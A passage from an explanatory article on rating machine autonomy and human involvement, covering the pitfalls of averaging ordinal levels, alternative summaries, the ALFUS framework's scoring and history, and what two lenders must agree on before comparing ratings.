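| | Checking documents | Interviewing applicants | Rejecting weak applications | Average | Average with the top level relabelled 10 |
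|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| Its rival | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The levels are only ordinal, so a comparison of averages can depend on how the levels are numbered. When they are numbered 1 to 5, the lender rates as less automated than its rival on average. Numbering them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 keeps the same order, but the lender then rates as more automated.

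Labeling the top level with any number above 6 would reverse the ranking. The original ranking therefore holds only if the step from 4 to 5 is less than twice as large as each step below it. Nobody has measured those steps, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, give a general test. If φ is any relabelling that keeps the order, a rule *F* for combining levels should satisfy:

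*F*(φ(*x*₁), …, φ(*x*ₙ)) = φ(*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ))

Relabelling the levels before combining them must give the same result as relabelling afterwards. The average does not meet this requirement. The lender's old average of 2.33 lies between levels 2 and 3, whose labels did not change, so its new label would also have to lie between 2 and 3, but averaging the new labels gives 4.0. The median, the lowest level and the highest level all meet the requirement. The lender's median is 1 and its rival's is 3 under either set of labels.

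Some researchers average ordinal data anyway. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on statistics in human–computer interaction research, argues against this but cites others who consider the usual methods robust enough. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) points out that people could devise and argue for infinitely many numberings of the same ordered classes. The lender could, for example, justify its numbers by the minutes of human work that each level involves, but if it knew the minutes, it could report them directly and would not need the levels.

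Some rankings hold under every relabelling. A third lender with levels 2, 3 and 5, for example, always has a higher average than either of the other two, because its levels, sorted from lowest to highest, are at least as high at every position. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) checks survey results in a similar way. In Gallup data from 2008 to 2017, no relabelling of the answers could reverse the negative association between unemployment and wellbeing, but a slight relabelling made a difference between ethnic groups statistically insignificant. Anyone who does average levels should at least run this check.

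### Profiles, shares and the lowest involvement

A profile avoids the problem by keeping the ratings separate. The lender's profile could show that the software rejects weak applications on its own, officers decide the rest, an appeals team can reverse a rejection, and an auditor checks a sample each year. This is the most informative summary, but it doesn't always show which of two lenders involves people more.

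The lender could instead report the share of cases decided at each level, with 60% decided by the software alone and 40% by officers. These shares come from counting applications, so arithmetic on them is valid whatever the levels are called. They can still mislead, because the software's share consists entirely of rejections. A rejected applicant would be more interested in the share of rejections made by people. If officers reject 100 of their 400 cases, that share is only 100 of 700, or about 14%.

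A third option is to report the lowest human involvement on any high-stakes task. Rejecting a loan is high-stakes, and the software does it alone, so the lender would get the rating for software that acts alone. The rule suits a regulator looking for the weakest point, but it gives the lender no credit for the officers' careful work on other cases or for improvements elsewhere. The result also depends on who decides which tasks are high-stakes.

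The risk tiers from Liu and colleagues follow a rule of this kind, since a single top score of 3 puts an agent in the highest tier. The published rules also use the average of the agent's scores, but the average never affects the tier. This is because a single 2 is enough for the middle tier if an agent has no 3, and an agent with only 1s always averages exactly 1.

### ALFUS and its three axes

The most developed attempt at one combined score is Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework for robots and uncrewed vehicles. The US standards institute, NIST, sponsored a working group of government laboratories, military users and contractors, which started in 2003 and held 17 workshops. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out the results.

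They use a washing machine to explain why human involvement alone is not enough. It needs nobody during a wash, but that doesn't make it highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore also rates how difficult the machine's work and surroundings are:

| Axis | What a rater scores |
|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Subtasks, decisions, teamwork, planning during the mission |
| Environmental complexity | Terrain, obstacles, weather, radio interference |
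| Human independence | The operator's share of mission time, the share of the plan that people made beforehand, the operator's workload |

One proposed measure of environmental complexity divides the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would be correct. The result is 1 in an open field, where every move is correct, and infinite in a place where no move is correct.

Human independence is the framework's only axis about people. Only supervisors, teammates and operators affect the level of autonomy, though the framework also lists mechanics or developers, and bystanders. Like most of the scales in the lender's table, the axis leaves out the design role.

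To score a mission, a rater divides it into subtasks and scores each one on the metrics for an axis. The rater then multiplies each score by a weight and averages the results. The subtask scores are combined in the same way into a score for the larger task, and so on up to the whole mission. In an example from a route reconnaissance mission, the vehicle has to move to a position at a safe distance. This subtask scores 6 on one metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2:

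(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The calculation divides by the number of metrics. A standard weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. With the published method, two scores of 10 would produce 11, which exceeds the ten-point scale. The example also breaks the framework's guidelines, which allow only weights of 0 and 1 until the group works out how to choose others. Choosing the weights is harder than correcting the arithmetic, because someone has to decide how much planning should count compared with teamwork.

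### From three scores to one

Huang and colleagues doubted that anyone should combine the three axes. They wrote that a single index was "probably an over-simplified" way to convey what a machine can do. They also noted that very different machines can have the same total:

| Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
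| 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |

An appendix nevertheless tries out a combined level, which is the sum of 0 to 3 points for each axis, with level 10 reserved for full autonomy. A machine that does the simplest task in a simple place, with an operator involved for at most about a third of the time, can get 0 + 0 + 3 = 3. A machine on a complex mission in a simple place gets 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 even if a person steers it by remote control throughout. The combined level therefore doesn't show how much a person is doing, which most people would expect a level of autonomy to show.

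The appendix presents the 0-to-3 scoring as a hypothesis and states that it assumes every step on every axis carries the same weight. *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (2019), a paper on software for military missions, describes the scoring as the way to obtain the overall ALFUS level, without mentioning that it is a hypothesis or that it assumes equal weights.

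The working group also considered taking the lowest score instead of adding scores. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, a set of briefing slides by Huang, compares the two methods for mission complexity. Adding is simple, but a system could reach a respectable level 7 despite very slow responses. Taking the lowest score gives more assurance, but makes machines expensive because they have to do well on everything. A possible compromise was to add scores within each of four groups (observe, orient, decide and act) and take the lowest of the four totals. This would prevent good observation from making up for bad decisions, but it would still add ordinal scores within each group.

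### What became of ALFUS

Many of the metrics in the 2007 framework did not have finished scales. The group had designed a spreadsheet to calculate the scores but was waiting for members to agree on the metrics before concentrating on updating it. In January 2008, the group joined SAE International, the association that publishes the driving levels, as a committee on performance measures.

The group's terms lasted longer than its scoring method. SAE International published the terms as a recommended practice in 2013. The current edition, *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (SAE International, 2025), has the status "stabilized", which SAE International (2011) defines as frozen at the last active revision. The 2025 edition contains terms and definitions but no method for calculating a combined level.

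Researchers have also continued to use one axis on its own. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) describes how to measure how independently a machine behaves and convert the result into a level of human independence. This method is more promising than the combined score because it measures one thing and bases the rating on behaviour.

Arguments over definitions continued after ALFUS, which was meant to settle them. In 2012, the Defense Science Board reported that the US armed services, and even groups within a single service, were still spending significant time and money on defining autonomy.

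### What two organisations must agree on first

Huang and colleagues were unsure whether scores from different programmes could be compared at all. An ant and a robot might both get the top level for human independence, for example, although they do very different things. Two lenders have an easier task because they do the same work, but they would still have to settle several points before rating anything:

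1. *The unit of rating.* Both need the same list of tasks, such as rejecting an application, granting a loan and deciding an appeal.
2. *The people who count.* They have to decide whether to include annotators who work for a contractor, for instance, and which role each group has.
3. *The levels.* They need the same written definitions and a rule for borderline cases, such as an officer who has a day to object but never opens the file.
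4. *Intended or observed use.* If they rate observed use, they need the same kinds of records from the same period, and both must include appeals or leave them out.
5. *The raters.* The same people should rate both lenders if possible. Two raters should independently rate a sample of tasks so that the lenders know how far a difference between them could be due to disagreement between raters.

Comparisons between lenders also have to allow for differences in the applications they receive. Suppose a second lender uses the same software and rules, but only 500 of its 1,000 weekly applications are weak, compared with 750 at the first. The software rejects 80% of weak applications by itself, which is 600 at the first lender and 400 at the second. The second lender could therefore advertise that people decide 60% of its cases, compared with 40% at the first, although both would treat the same applicant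 identically. Reporting the share separately for weak applications, or recalculating both totals for an agreed mix of weak and other applications, would remove this false difference.

Finally, they should choose how to summarise the ratings before seeing the results. In the earlier example with three tasks, the lender looks less automated than its rival by the median level (1 against 3) but more automated by the highest level (5 against 3). Both are valid ways to summarise ordered levels, so each company could defend whichever favours it.
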